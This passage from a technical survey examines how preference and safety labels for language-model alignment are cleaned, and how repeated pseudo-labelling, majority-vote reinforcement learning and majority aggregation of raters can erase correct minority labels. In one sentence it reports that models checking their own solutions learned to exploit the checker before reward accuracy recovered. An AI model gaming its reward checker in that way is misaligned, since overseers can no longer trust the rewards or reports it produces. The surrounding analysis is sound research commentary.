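The researchers looked at three pairs from each of three levels of difficulty. The easiest pairs had correct labels and simple English prompts, and contrasted a clear answer with one full of giggling and emojis. The pairs from around the 60% mark, where performance began to decline, also had correct labels, but they involved adding large numbers, making logical inferences and translating Japanese into Filipino. At least two of the three hardest pairs had wrong labels. In one, the rater had preferred a gushing speech about World Cup tickets to the correct one-word answer.

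Nine pairs are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that many of the examples ranked most difficult are labeling errors, and that correctly labeled examples of demanding or rare tasks rank just below them. If so, removing a small share from the top of the ranking would remove mostly errors, but removing much more would also discard the correct examples in mathematics and less common languages.

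Test scores support this. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, Mistral 7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO but only 14.5% after training on the easier half of the pairs, although its win rate had more than doubled. Training on the easiest 60% brought the score back up to 28.6%. Gao, Li and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the missing maths examples and partly to correct answers in the wrong format. The other three models also scored lower than with ordinary DPO, by 0.8 to 6.1 points.

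### The opposite advice

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend keeping the difficult pairs and discarding the easy ones. They rank pairs by the implicit reward gap *g* and train on the 10% with the smallest gaps. The loss, −ln σ(*g*), rises as *g* falls, so these are the high-loss pairs that Gao, Li and colleagues would drop first. The main difference is that Qi and colleagues calculated the gap with a public model that had already had alignment training, not with models trained on the same dataset.

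Qi and colleagues base their argument on how strongly each pair affects training. In DPO, a pair's influence is proportional to σ(−*g*), which is about 5% when the gap *g* is 3, 50% when it is 0 and 95% when it is −3. Easy pairs therefore teach the model little. But a pair with a wrong label usually has a negative gap, so it influences training more than a pair with a gap of zero. Qi and colleagues' theory assumes the data is well labelled and sets negative gaps aside, yet their method selects those pairs first.

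Even so, it worked fairly well. They trained reward models on four datasets and tested them on a standard benchmark. These are the accuracies on its safety and reasoning questions.

| Training data | Safety, all pairs | Safety, smallest gaps | Reasoning, all pairs | Reasoning, smallest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 79.1% | 80.6% | 56.2% | 55.3% |
| Skywork | 80.1% | 84.5% | 83.5% | 61.4% |
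| UltraFeedback | 74.2% | 76.3% | 70.6% | 69.0% |
| RLHFlow | 80.8% | 82.2% | 77.2% | 69.9% |

With a tenth of the data, accuracy rose on safety questions and fell on reasoning questions every time. This is the most direct evidence in the dispute that pairs with small gaps can be valuable for safety. Chat models trained on the same selections also had win rates 0.2 to 2.7 points higher than those of models trained on all the data.

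The method failed when Qi and colleagues kept only the 5% of SHP pairs with the smallest gaps, and accuracy on safety questions fell to 61.8%. Too little data probably doesn't fully explain the failure, because this selection contained about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the successful selection from UltraFeedback. Wrong labels may have been especially common among the pairs with the smallest gaps, as they were among the hardest pairs that Gao, Li and colleagues read.

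Qi and colleagues also report outperforming the method of Gao, Li and colleagues, but this comparison is weak evidence. They describe that method as selecting pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, whereas the original uses loss on unseen data. They also kept 10% of the pairs with it instead of half.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, attribute poor results on hard pairs to the training method. They measured difficulty by the gap between a language model's ratings of the two answers, and confirmed that DPO does worse on pairs with small gaps. When two answers are nearly alike, DPO can make both less probable, even though it is meant to make the preferred one more probable. They therefore used DPO for the easier pairs, then trained the model to imitate the preferred answers in the 7,387 hardest pairs.

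With Llama 3 8B, this method had a win rate of 36.7%, compared with 16.8% for ordinary DPO, though it did worse than DPO on another benchmark of difficult prompts. It also did better than discarding the hard pairs once the comparison allowed for judges' preference for long answers. The benefit depended on restricting imitation to the hardest tenth or so of the data. Extending it to half the data reduced the win rate to 2.6%.

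Pang and colleagues also retested the method of Gao, Li and colleagues and got inconsistent results. The method raised Llama 3 8B's win rate to 30.4% on UltraFeedback but lowered it from 12.2% to 5.2% on a smaller dataset. With a version of Llama already trained to follow instructions, the win rate fell from 20.3% to 1.1%, a drop so large that it may be due to unsuitable settings.

Part of the disagreement is over what "difficult" means. Gao, Li and colleagues found that the gaps in both reward-model scores and GPT-4 ratings overlapped heavily between their easy and difficult pairs. Many of the pairs that Pang and colleagues call difficult would therefore be easy by Gao and Li's measure. None of these researchers tracked correct and incorrect labels separately, so their results show which selections of pairs trained better models, but not which labels were right.

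### Information that helps to separate them

A difficulty score works well for identifying ordinary examples with correct labels, which models learn early and predict confidently. Among the remaining examples, it can't separate wrong labels from hard examples with correct labels. Chen and colleagues combined a difficulty score with two other scores and tested them on photographs at 5% corruption. A randomly chosen corrupted photograph ranked as riskier than a randomly chosen correct one at least 96% of the time. Even in the best version, two thirds of the photographs removed were correct, because correct photographs were so much more numerous.

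A larger model can help distinguish a hard example from a wrong label. Gao, Li and colleagues found that pairs that were easy for a small model were usually easy for a larger one, and that pairs that were difficult for the larger model were usually difficult for the small one. If a pair is difficult for a small model but not for a larger one, the small model probably lacks the ability, so the label should stay. If the pair is difficult for both, the label may be wrong or the example may be hard for every available model.

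Comparing two different kinds of score also helps. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, describe a pair in which a reward model gave the wrong answer a lead of 6.2 points, while the chat model's implicit rewards favoured the right answer by 5.5. A method that looks for pairs the chat model has yet to learn would add the two figures together and rate this mislabelled pair as exceptionally valuable, at 11.7. Huang and colleagues ignore the signs and subtract instead:

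value = |reward-model gap| − |implicit gap|

The pair now gets 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. Pairs get high values when the reward model is confident and the chat model is undecided, as one would expect of a hard example with a clear answer. GPT-4 agreed with the labels notably more often on pairs selected this way than on pairs selected by adding the figures.

The formula still gives a low value to a correct label that the chat model confidently contradicts. This could easily happen with a harmful request disguised as a lesson plan, or a threat that only some readers recognise. In such cases, someone who understands the subject and the labelling standard has to read the example.

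## What happens when cleaning and training repeat

Few developers can pay someone to read every example with a doubtful label, so many let a model settle those labels and then train on the result. If they repeat the process, the model's mistakes in the first round become training data for the second. The case for repeating it is that cleaner labels should produce a better model, which should then clean more accurately.

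### Pseudo-labels and confirmation bias

Researchers in image recognition studied this loop early, for a slightly different purpose. They had a few labelled photographs and many unlabelled ones, so they let a model label the rest and then learn from its own labels, called pseudo-labels. Training on labelled and unlabelled photographs together is called semi-supervised learning. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) used pseudo-labels in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*.

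1. Train a network briefly on the labelled photographs alone.
2. Have it estimate the probability of each class for every unlabelled photograph, and store those probabilities as the pseudo-label.
3. Train on all the photographs for one pass.
4. Replace the pseudo-labels with the network's latest estimates and return to step 3.

If the network classifies a dog as a cat in step 2, step 3 trains it on that wrong label. Its next estimate is more confident, so step 4 stores a stronger version of the same mistake. This feedback is called confirmation bias. Arazo and colleagues found that the network's confidence in its wrong predictions increased greatly as training went on.

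They tested two remedies on CIFAR-10. The first puts at least 16 labelled photographs in every training batch of 100. An ordinary batch would contain about one, because only 500 photographs in the whole collection are labelled. The second remedy, mixup, blends pairs of photographs and their labels in the same proportion, which makes the network less confident in its predictions.

| Method | Error with 500 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
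|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 labelled photographs per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

The remedies mattered far more when labels were scarce. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also reports that confirmation bias gets worse with fewer labels, and that accurate pseudo-labels help most at the start of training. A rare kind of harmful request may have the same problem even in a very large dataset, because only a handful of its examples have reliable labels.

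### Who gains from pseudo-labels

Pseudo-labels usually raise average accuracy, but Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, asked whether every group shares in the gain. They measured this with a benefit ratio:

benefit ratio = (accuracy with pseudo-labels − starting accuracy) / (accuracy with all true labels − starting accuracy)

The starting accuracy comes from a model trained only on the few labelled examples. Suppose a group starts at 60% accuracy. If it would reach 80% with true labels and reaches 75% with pseudo-labels, its benefit ratio is 75%. A negative ratio means the pseudo-labels made the model less accurate for that group.

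The classes that the first model already recognised well tended to have higher ratios, for both photographs and texts. The classes were equally large, so rarity didn't cause the difference. Pseudo-labels help the model by giving it more examples, but some of them are wrong. According to Zhu, Luo and Liu, the harm from wrong labels can exceed the benefit of more examples where the first model makes enough mistakes.

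They also trained a model to recognise toxic comments, starting from 400 labelled ones, and grouped the test comments by label and by the race they mentioned. Three of the eight groups ended up worse off, with ratios of −9.6% for toxic comments mentioning white people, −8.3% for harmless comments mentioning Black people and −13.8% for harmless comments mentioning Latino people. The other five had ratios of 22% to 29%.

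Giving the groups equal weight in both the labelled and unlabelled data reduced the standard deviation of the ratios from 19.3 to 15.3 points. Doubling the number of labelled comments as well reduced it to 7.6, and no group lost. With so few labels, the figures for single groups are unreliable. For example, the ratio for toxic comments mentioning white people rose from −9.6% to 40.6% when the groups were balanced. So the evidence that some groups can lose is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of which ones do.

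### One disputed region over three rounds

Repeated cleaning can do the same to a group of labels that starts out fairly large. Suppose that 40% of the examples in some region have the label "harmful" and 60% have "harmless", and that a program flips a label when at least six of its ten nearest neighbours disagree. If the neighbours are independent draws from the region, a "harmful" label survives 36.7% of the time, and a "harmless" label becomes "harmful" 16.6% of the time. The new share of "harmful" labels is

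0.40 × 0.367 + 0.60 × 0.166 ≈ 0.247

The second round starts from this lower share, so the chances are worse. A "harmful" label now survives only 7.4% of the time, and 1.8% of "harmless" labels flip the other way:

0.247 × 0.074 + 0.753 × 0.018 ≈ 0.032

After a third round, fewer than one label in a million is "harmful".

This calculation gives the same result whether the 40% are all mistakes or are correct labels on requests that really are harmful.

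| | Share labelled "harmful" | Labels correct if the 40% were mistakes | Labels correct if every label was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before cleaning | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| After one round | 25% | 75% | 65% |
| After two rounds | 3% | 97% | 60% |

Repeated cleaning and training therefore removes both errors and minority views very effectively, for the same reason. A label that starts with a 45% share lasts only slightly longer, falling to 37%, then 18%, then under 1%.

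Real neighbours aren't independent, so clustered minority labels may survive many rounds, while scattered ones disappear faster than the average suggests. The loss also depends on updating the labels between rounds. If the program used the original labels and the same embeddings for every vote, the second round would give the same result as the first and the share would stay at 25%.

### Repeated relabelling and self-curation

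In *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2020) ran a very similar loop on photographs. They trained a network, used its internal representations as embeddings, relabelled each photograph by a vote of its neighbours, and trained a fresh network on the new labels. After several rounds, the method reached 76.78% accuracy on a large collection of clothing photographs with real labelling errors, better than the existing correction methods they compared it with.

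They also noticed that the neighbour vote "corrects" hard examples along with wrong labels. This leaves a dataset that is easier to learn, and the network soon stops improving. They therefore kept the original labels in the training loss, with a weight that starts at 100% and shrinks each round. This slows the loop, but the original labels eventually stop affecting training.

Repetition can also help with labels written by language models. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that improved a text classifier's performance by about 7% on average. The method accepts a single label only when an example's neighbours largely agree on it. Otherwise it keeps two or more candidates, which gives the model time to improve before one is chosen. A candidate gains weight each time the model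 being trained predicts it. A correct label still has to be common enough among the neighbours to become a candidate, and the choice between candidates still depends on the model's own predictions.

For preference data, the closest equivalent is self-curation. In *Preference Consistency Matters*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2025) train proxy models on a preference dataset, use them to find "ambiguous" annotations in it, and remove those annotations before training the final model. They report marked improvement on various instruction-following tasks. Yeh and Li got mixed results from a similar method that used eight models trained on the data being cleaned.

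A proxy model learns what most raters prefer. If four fifths of them favour cautious answers to medical questions, the proxy will predict that preference and may well flag the other raters' judgements as inconsistent. A single cleaning pass removes some of these judgements. If the developer then trains the next proxy on the remaining data, it will predict the majority preference with more confidence and assign the remaining minority judgements an even lower probability. Developers couldn't tell from scores on instruction-following tasks which raters' preferences had been removed.

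### Rewarding the majority answer

In 2025, several groups made the loop part of training. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on questions that come without reference answers. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that get a reward. In TTRL, the model answers each question 64 times, and the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. After an update, the model answers again and a new vote determines the next rewards.

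A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, and from 31.1% to 54.9% on average over four benchmarks. In one test, the trained model's single answers were over 20 points more accurate than the original model's majority vote. On a maths benchmark, the results were close to those from training with the true answers. But accuracy rose less on harder questions. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model separately on each of five difficulty levels, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest and 17 on the hardest.

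They explain the success partly by what they call a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, the majority answer was right only 37% of the time at first, but 92% of the rewards were right. This was because the model's wrong answers were so scattered that, even when the majority answer was wrong, most of them differed from it and correctly received no reward. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) adds that when a model errs in different ways on different questions, the effects of those errors on training tend to cancel out.

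Neither explanation is very reassuring for safety labels. If the only possible answers are "safe" and "harmful", wrong answers can't scatter, and a wrong majority gives every answer the wrong reward. Systematic errors, such as taking any request framed as fiction to be harmless, don't cancel out either. Even with open-ended answers, a shared mistake can make most of the rewards wrong. *TRUER* (2026) describes 32 responses, of which 18 share one wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 are wrong in other ways. Majority voting rewards the 18 and gives the 10 nothing, so 28 of the 32 rewards are wrong.

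Taking more votes doesn't solve this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong pseudo-label on a question with two possible answers. Let *V* be the chance that the sampled majority differs from the answer the model favours overall. Then

chance of a wrong pseudo-label = V if the favoured answer is right, and 1 − V if it is wrong

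More votes make *V* smaller, which helps in the first case and hurts in the second. If each answer is right 40% of the time, increasing the votes from 5 to 65 cuts the majority's accuracy from 32% to about 5%. Wang and colleagues note that a model generally can't identify such questions without outside supervision, because a confident majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Their training method matched or beat the best existing one in 24 of 30 settings, but it deals only with the sampling error.

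According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the loop should keep helping as long as the majority answer is more accurate than single answers in every round. Majority votes between two answers fail this condition from the start on hard questions, where a model is wrong more often than right.

### How the loop collapses

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what repeated rewards do to one question. If *p* is the model's probability of giving the majority answer, a full update changes it to

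p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. Each update thus multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. If the factor is 2, a probability of 40% becomes 57%, then 73%, then 84%. Actual training takes smaller steps in the same direction. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also proves that the model's favourite answer approaches certainty, right or wrong.

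Experiments mostly support this. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for its own confidence, only three of its top answers changed in correctness, with two becoming right and one becoming wrong. In a longer run on about 17,000 problems, majority rewards at first worked as well as rewards based on true answers. Later, the model's answers became more consistent but less accurate. Even the most stable of the many settings the researchers tried collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

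A collapsed model may give the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. It earned the full reward both times because all its attempts agreed.

In He and colleagues' tests, training on 128 questions or fewer was stable, but training on 512 or more always ended in collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation. A habit that affects all questions, such as favouring one number, is reinforced by training on every question, while the answer to any one question is reinforced only by its own small share of the training. With more questions, each answer takes longer to settle, so the shared habit has more time to spread. In Ding's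 simplest model, with two possible answers and three attempts per question, the habit grows as long as the model typically gives its most common answer less than about 79% of the time. Contested judgements would often fall in that range. In a small network built like a language model, blocking the shared habit prevented collapse, and allowing it again brought collapse back. The theory ranked that network's training runs by their risk of collapse, but its forecasts were right no more often than predicting collapse every time.

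Serious losses can occur well before a collapse, without lowering average accuracy. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through training with three models. They classed 21.6% of the problems as degraded and only 0.7% as newly learned. The weakest model's average accuracy on one maths benchmark rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, even though they classed 53.8% of its problems as degraded. The model improved mostly by becoming more consistent on problems it could already solve.

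The correct answer won about 58% of the early votes on problems that the weakest model ended up failing. By the last third of training it won almost none, and such problems rarely recovered. The worked example shows the same pattern, but with neighbouring labels instead of a model's own answers.

### What breaks the loop

The best-supported safeguard is a fixed set of trusted labels reused throughout training. In Arazo and colleagues' experiment with 500 labels, including at least 16 labelled photographs in each batch cut the error from 52.4% to 35.1% without mixup and from 32.1% to 13.7% with it. Increasing the number to 64 per batch raised the error to 19.4%. For preference data, the repeated labelling and training behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* also worked much better with human guidance than without it.

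Trusted labels need extra influence, because protecting them from change does little to preserve the rest. Suppose that people verify and lock a quarter of the labels in the disputed region, and 40% of those are "harmful". Under the same neighbour rule, the unverified "harmful" labels still disappear almost completely within three rounds. "Harmful" labels settle at about 10% of the region, and nearly all of them are locked. A trusted set also can't help with kinds of harm that it doesn't contain.

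An independent labeller addresses the problem more directly, since its errors don't grow with the model's. In *JURY-RL* (2026), voting selects a candidate answer, and a formal proof check determines whether it is rewarded. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers, so that a popular but false one doesn't gain votes from round to round. He and colleagues had models check their own solutions to arithmetic puzzles, where checking is much easier than solving. The rewards became less accurate at first, as the model learned to exploit the checker, but their accuracy then recovered, and real performance kept rising.

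A proof checker can't determine whether a remark is a threat, so safety data needs a person or a quite different model to check it. A cheaper substitute is to compare the model's answers to two wordings of the same question. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that this kept the vote's accuracy stable, while accuracy fell sharply under plain majority voting. But the comparison would miss any bias that affects both wordings alike.

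Confidence thresholds have weaker support. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when the vote meets strict consensus criteria. This avoids many doubtful labels, but a confident majority can still be wrong. A single threshold also favours examples that are easy for the model, which is the reason to set one for each class. One version of Kong and colleagues' loop does this by taking the same number of low-loss examples from every class, keeping their labels, and relabelling everything else by comparison with them. They adopted it because using every label as a reference worked badly when many were wrong, so it is better evidence for choosing references carefully than for choosing them by class. The toxic-comment results give some indirect support for choosing by class, since balancing the groups narrowed the differences in benefit.

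The simplest safeguard is to limit the number of rounds. Majority rewards tend to help early and do harm later, so stopping in time keeps much of the gain. To protect minority answers, though, training has to stop very early. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, the leading answer did not change on any of the 1,792 decided questions. Average accuracy may still be rising when questions are decided, so it is a poor signal for when to stop.

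Lin and colleagues instead track how often the majority answer to each question changes, which requires no true labels. While the majority answer is still changing, their method reduces its reward and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes, so rarer answers get no protection. Once the majority answer to a contested question settles, the method skips many of the updates on that question. With the weakest model, this cut the share of degraded problems from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2%. Protecting minority answers therefore improved the average as well, at least where each question had one right answer.

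For contested labels, the right number of rounds depends on whether the minority labels are correct. In the worked example, stopping after one round leaves 25% of the region labelled "harmful" instead of 3%. If those labels are mistakes, a second round would fix most of the ones that remain. If they are correct, the first round has already removed nearly two thirds of them.

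## When the people who label the data disagree

A minority view can disappear before any cleaning program runs, when a developer combines several raters' answers into one label. Suppose ten people judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. Three belong to the same religious minority, and all three call it unsafe because it jokes about a rumour that mobs have used to justify attacks on their community. The other seven don't know the rumour and call the answer safe. If the developer stores only the majority label, "safe", as often happens, nobody who opens the dataset later can tell that the vote was 7–3 rather than unanimous.

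Ten raters would be generous. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, put the usual number at three to five per conversation. With panels that small, the minority view sometimes wins by luck. If 30% of the rater pool would call this kind of answer unsafe, a random panel of three has an "unsafe" majority with probability

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22

So 22% of the labels on such answers are "unsafe", although 30% of the votes were. A cleaner that compares neighbours treats these labels as scattered errors. If it flips every label that differs from those of at least six of ten independent neighbours, fewer than 2% of the labels are "unsafe" after one round.

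Requiring a majority vote is a choice. Under the 30% rule used for the comments that Docta cleaned, three votes in ten would have been enough to label a comment toxic. But a threshold that low also lets three careless raters in ten mark harmless text as toxic.

### Differences between groups of raters

If dissenting votes were random, using the majority label would mostly remove mistakes. Aroyo and colleagues built the DICES dataset to test whether dissent is random. In its more balanced half, 123 raters in the United States all judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, defined by three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and was counted as judging a conversation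 "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any of them.

After the researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, 60% of the remaining verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than members of other groups did. The paper charts the groups' verdicts side by side but concludes only that some demographic traits affect safety judgements more than others.

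The crowd's majority and a trust-and-safety expert disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all the conversations, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. A model trained on the majority labels would learn that the conversations in that 30% were acceptable.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a better source for effect sizes. In that study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated an unfiltered model's answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants. These figures come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating,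 not differences in average scores. Politics, ethnicity and age made no significant difference to toxicity ratings.

People in the same group also disagreed a good deal. Agreement about toxicity within the six groups the researchers compared ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Three raters with a shared background will therefore often disagree.

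*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) also found that raters' backgrounds explain only a little of the variation in their ratings. The study had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100, and included many borderline prompts by design. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as a risk to children, explained 27%. People who had seen more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Li and colleagues point out that traits could never have explained much in this study, because most of the variation comes from the prompts.

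Groups differ on average, but individuals differ much more. A cleaner that deletes minority labels will probably remove more labels from some groups than from others, but many of the deleted labels will come from people whose age, sex or ethnicity would not have predicted their views. Broad categories can also hide smaller ones. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) notes that people with two marginalised identities may see things differently from people with only one.

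### Random or principled disagreement

Disagreement can come from the text, the task or the rater, and in each case it may be systematic or random, according to the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026). In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for the causes in two preference datasets where several raters judged each pair of answers. Raters preferred opposite answers in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded every likely reason for the split.

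| Reason for the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answers | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Vague prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

Most of these disagreements are differences of taste. Preferring short answers is hardly a matter of principle, but it is not a mistake either. The safety cases are a minority and occur only in MultiPref.

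The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues had to restore. Developers who download it therefore start without many of the contested cases. Training on combined scores then hides the disagreement in those that remain. One reward model scored the two answers almost as far apart when raters strongly disagreed (1.34 points on average) as when they agreed (1.57 points).

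Experts also disagree, and their disagreement is sometimes harder to resolve. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to messages about mental health, after a 90-minute session to agree on how to use the eight rating scales. Real differences between the answers accounted for 9% to 30% of the variation in ratings, depending on the scale. The usual minimum for this measure of reliability is 40%. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicidal thoughts than about those on attention deficit disorder.

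Much of the disagreement followed a pattern. One scale measured whether the answer made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers 2 out of 5 and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy. When the lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the strict one gave a 2 in 96% of cases, and averaging those two scores gives a 3, which neither of them would have given.

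Jafari and colleagues describe this as a conflict of values that averaging cannot resolve. That seems right for the question of which standard is better, but a developer could remove most of the disagreement on this scale by stating which standard to apply. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how common each view is in the profession.

Nobody can tell from stored labels alone which kind of disagreement produced them. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* for data in which each anonymous rater has to choose one of two options. For example, the same 30% vote for "unsafe" could arise because three raters in ten firmly hold that view, because every rater would say "unsafe" three times in ten at random, or because some raters had no view and picked an option only because the form required one.

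Asking the same people twice separates firm views from whims:

persistent disagreement = 2 × (D_between − D_within)

Here D_between is the chance that two different raters disagree, and D_within is the chance that one rater gives different answers on two occasions. If three raters in ten always say "unsafe" and seven always say "safe", D_between is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 and D_within is 0, so persistent disagreement is 0.84. If every rater instead answers at random, with a 0.3 chance of saying "unsafe", both chances are 0.42 and persistent disagreement is 0. Detecting raters who have no view requires a different change, such as letting them abstain.

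The formula assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first. People who remember their first answer tend to repeat it, so a passing judgment can look like a settled opinion. The formula also needs a lot of data. In their simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 single votes per question and up to 64 repeated votes. A developer with three to five raters per example couldn't apply the formula to each example, but could estimate persistent disagreement for a whole category, such as jokes about religion.

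### The case that many ratings are not preferences

Keeping minority labels makes sense only if they record what the raters believe. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't reflect real beliefs. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of training a model on people's ratings.) They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway. Other people form a view on the spot, based on whatever the question's wording brings to mind.

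The researchers looked for the same behaviour in PluriHarms and in PRISM, a dataset in which people chat with language models and score the replies from 1 to 100. They used embeddings to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, compared with 36% of 673 in PluriHarms. In their robustness check on about 44,000 PRISM pairs, the rate was 55%, so the true figure for PRISM is unclear.

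In 44 of the PRISM cases, the same person gave clearly different scores to the same exchange. One person rated a reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases, had constructed one on the spot in 14, and had misunderstood or not paid attention in four. In the remaining case, they found a real but unsettled view.

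This is weaker evidence about safety labels than it looks, because all 25 ratings without a preference concerned small talk or factual questions rather than taste or values. That is largely because the coding reserved the category for content on which nobody could plausibly have a preference. Arbitrary ratings of greetings are a good reason to delete those ratings, but we can infer little from them about a rater who sees a threat.

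PluriHarms provides a more relevant test, with three pairs of prompts that ask for essentially the same thing in different words. The same person's two ratings were within 15 points in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Three pairs are very few, and a single researcher decided that they were equivalent. Still, if about a sixth of harm ratings depend heavily on wording, some minority labels in any dataset must be accidents.

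Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points.

1. Three language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and only unanimous assignments count.
2. For each rater, the researchers calculate the variance of the ratings within each theme that has at least five prompts.
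3. They calculate the average variance of random sets of the same size, drawn from all of that rater's ratings.
4. They divide the first variance by the second. A ratio well below 1 means that the rater treats prompts on one theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means that the theme makes no difference.

They then split the raters into two halves at the median ratio. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters from one half, took a majority vote on whether the rating was above 50, and compared the result with votes drawn from all raters.

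The paper's appendix gives smaller effects than its summary. Using only the more consistent half flipped the label on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11 labels. The summary's 18.6% appears to be the two added together. Its 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so excluding the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. Labels also flip more easily here than in ordinary data because Li and colleagues chose so many borderline prompts, but a filter that changes one label in nine is still far from harmless.

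### Testing raters against themselves or against the majority

Both sides of this dispute want to remove unreliable ratings, but which ratings they remove depends heavily on what each rating has to match. For example, most raters might call a set of conversations safe while a consistent minority calls them unsafe.

| Rater | Agreement with own earlier answers | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
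| Firmly shares the majority view | 100% | 100% |
| Firmly holds the minority view | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Always reads the scale backwards | 100% | 0% |

A filter based on agreement with the majority would drop an annotator who consistently dissents before one who answers at random. Repeating questions and filtering for consistent answers would keep the dissenter and drop the random annotator. But this check can't distinguish a dissenter from someone who misreads the scale every time, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that finding people who misread it requires interviews or other methods.

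In *FGD-Align*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) present a training method that they say preserves minority preferences. It starts from the median rating and repeatedly recalculates a consensus, giving less weight to raters who are further from it and none to those beyond a limit. If seven raters strongly prefer one answer and three strongly prefer the other, the three get no weight in the consensus. The method then gives each rater a "consistency score", which measures how close they are to that consensus. A later step uses all the ratings again, but weights them by their rank on this score. The method's main measure of success on disputed pairs is whether the model is unsure which answer is better. Uncertainty is better than false confidence, but a model can be unsure without having learned anything about what the minority thinks.

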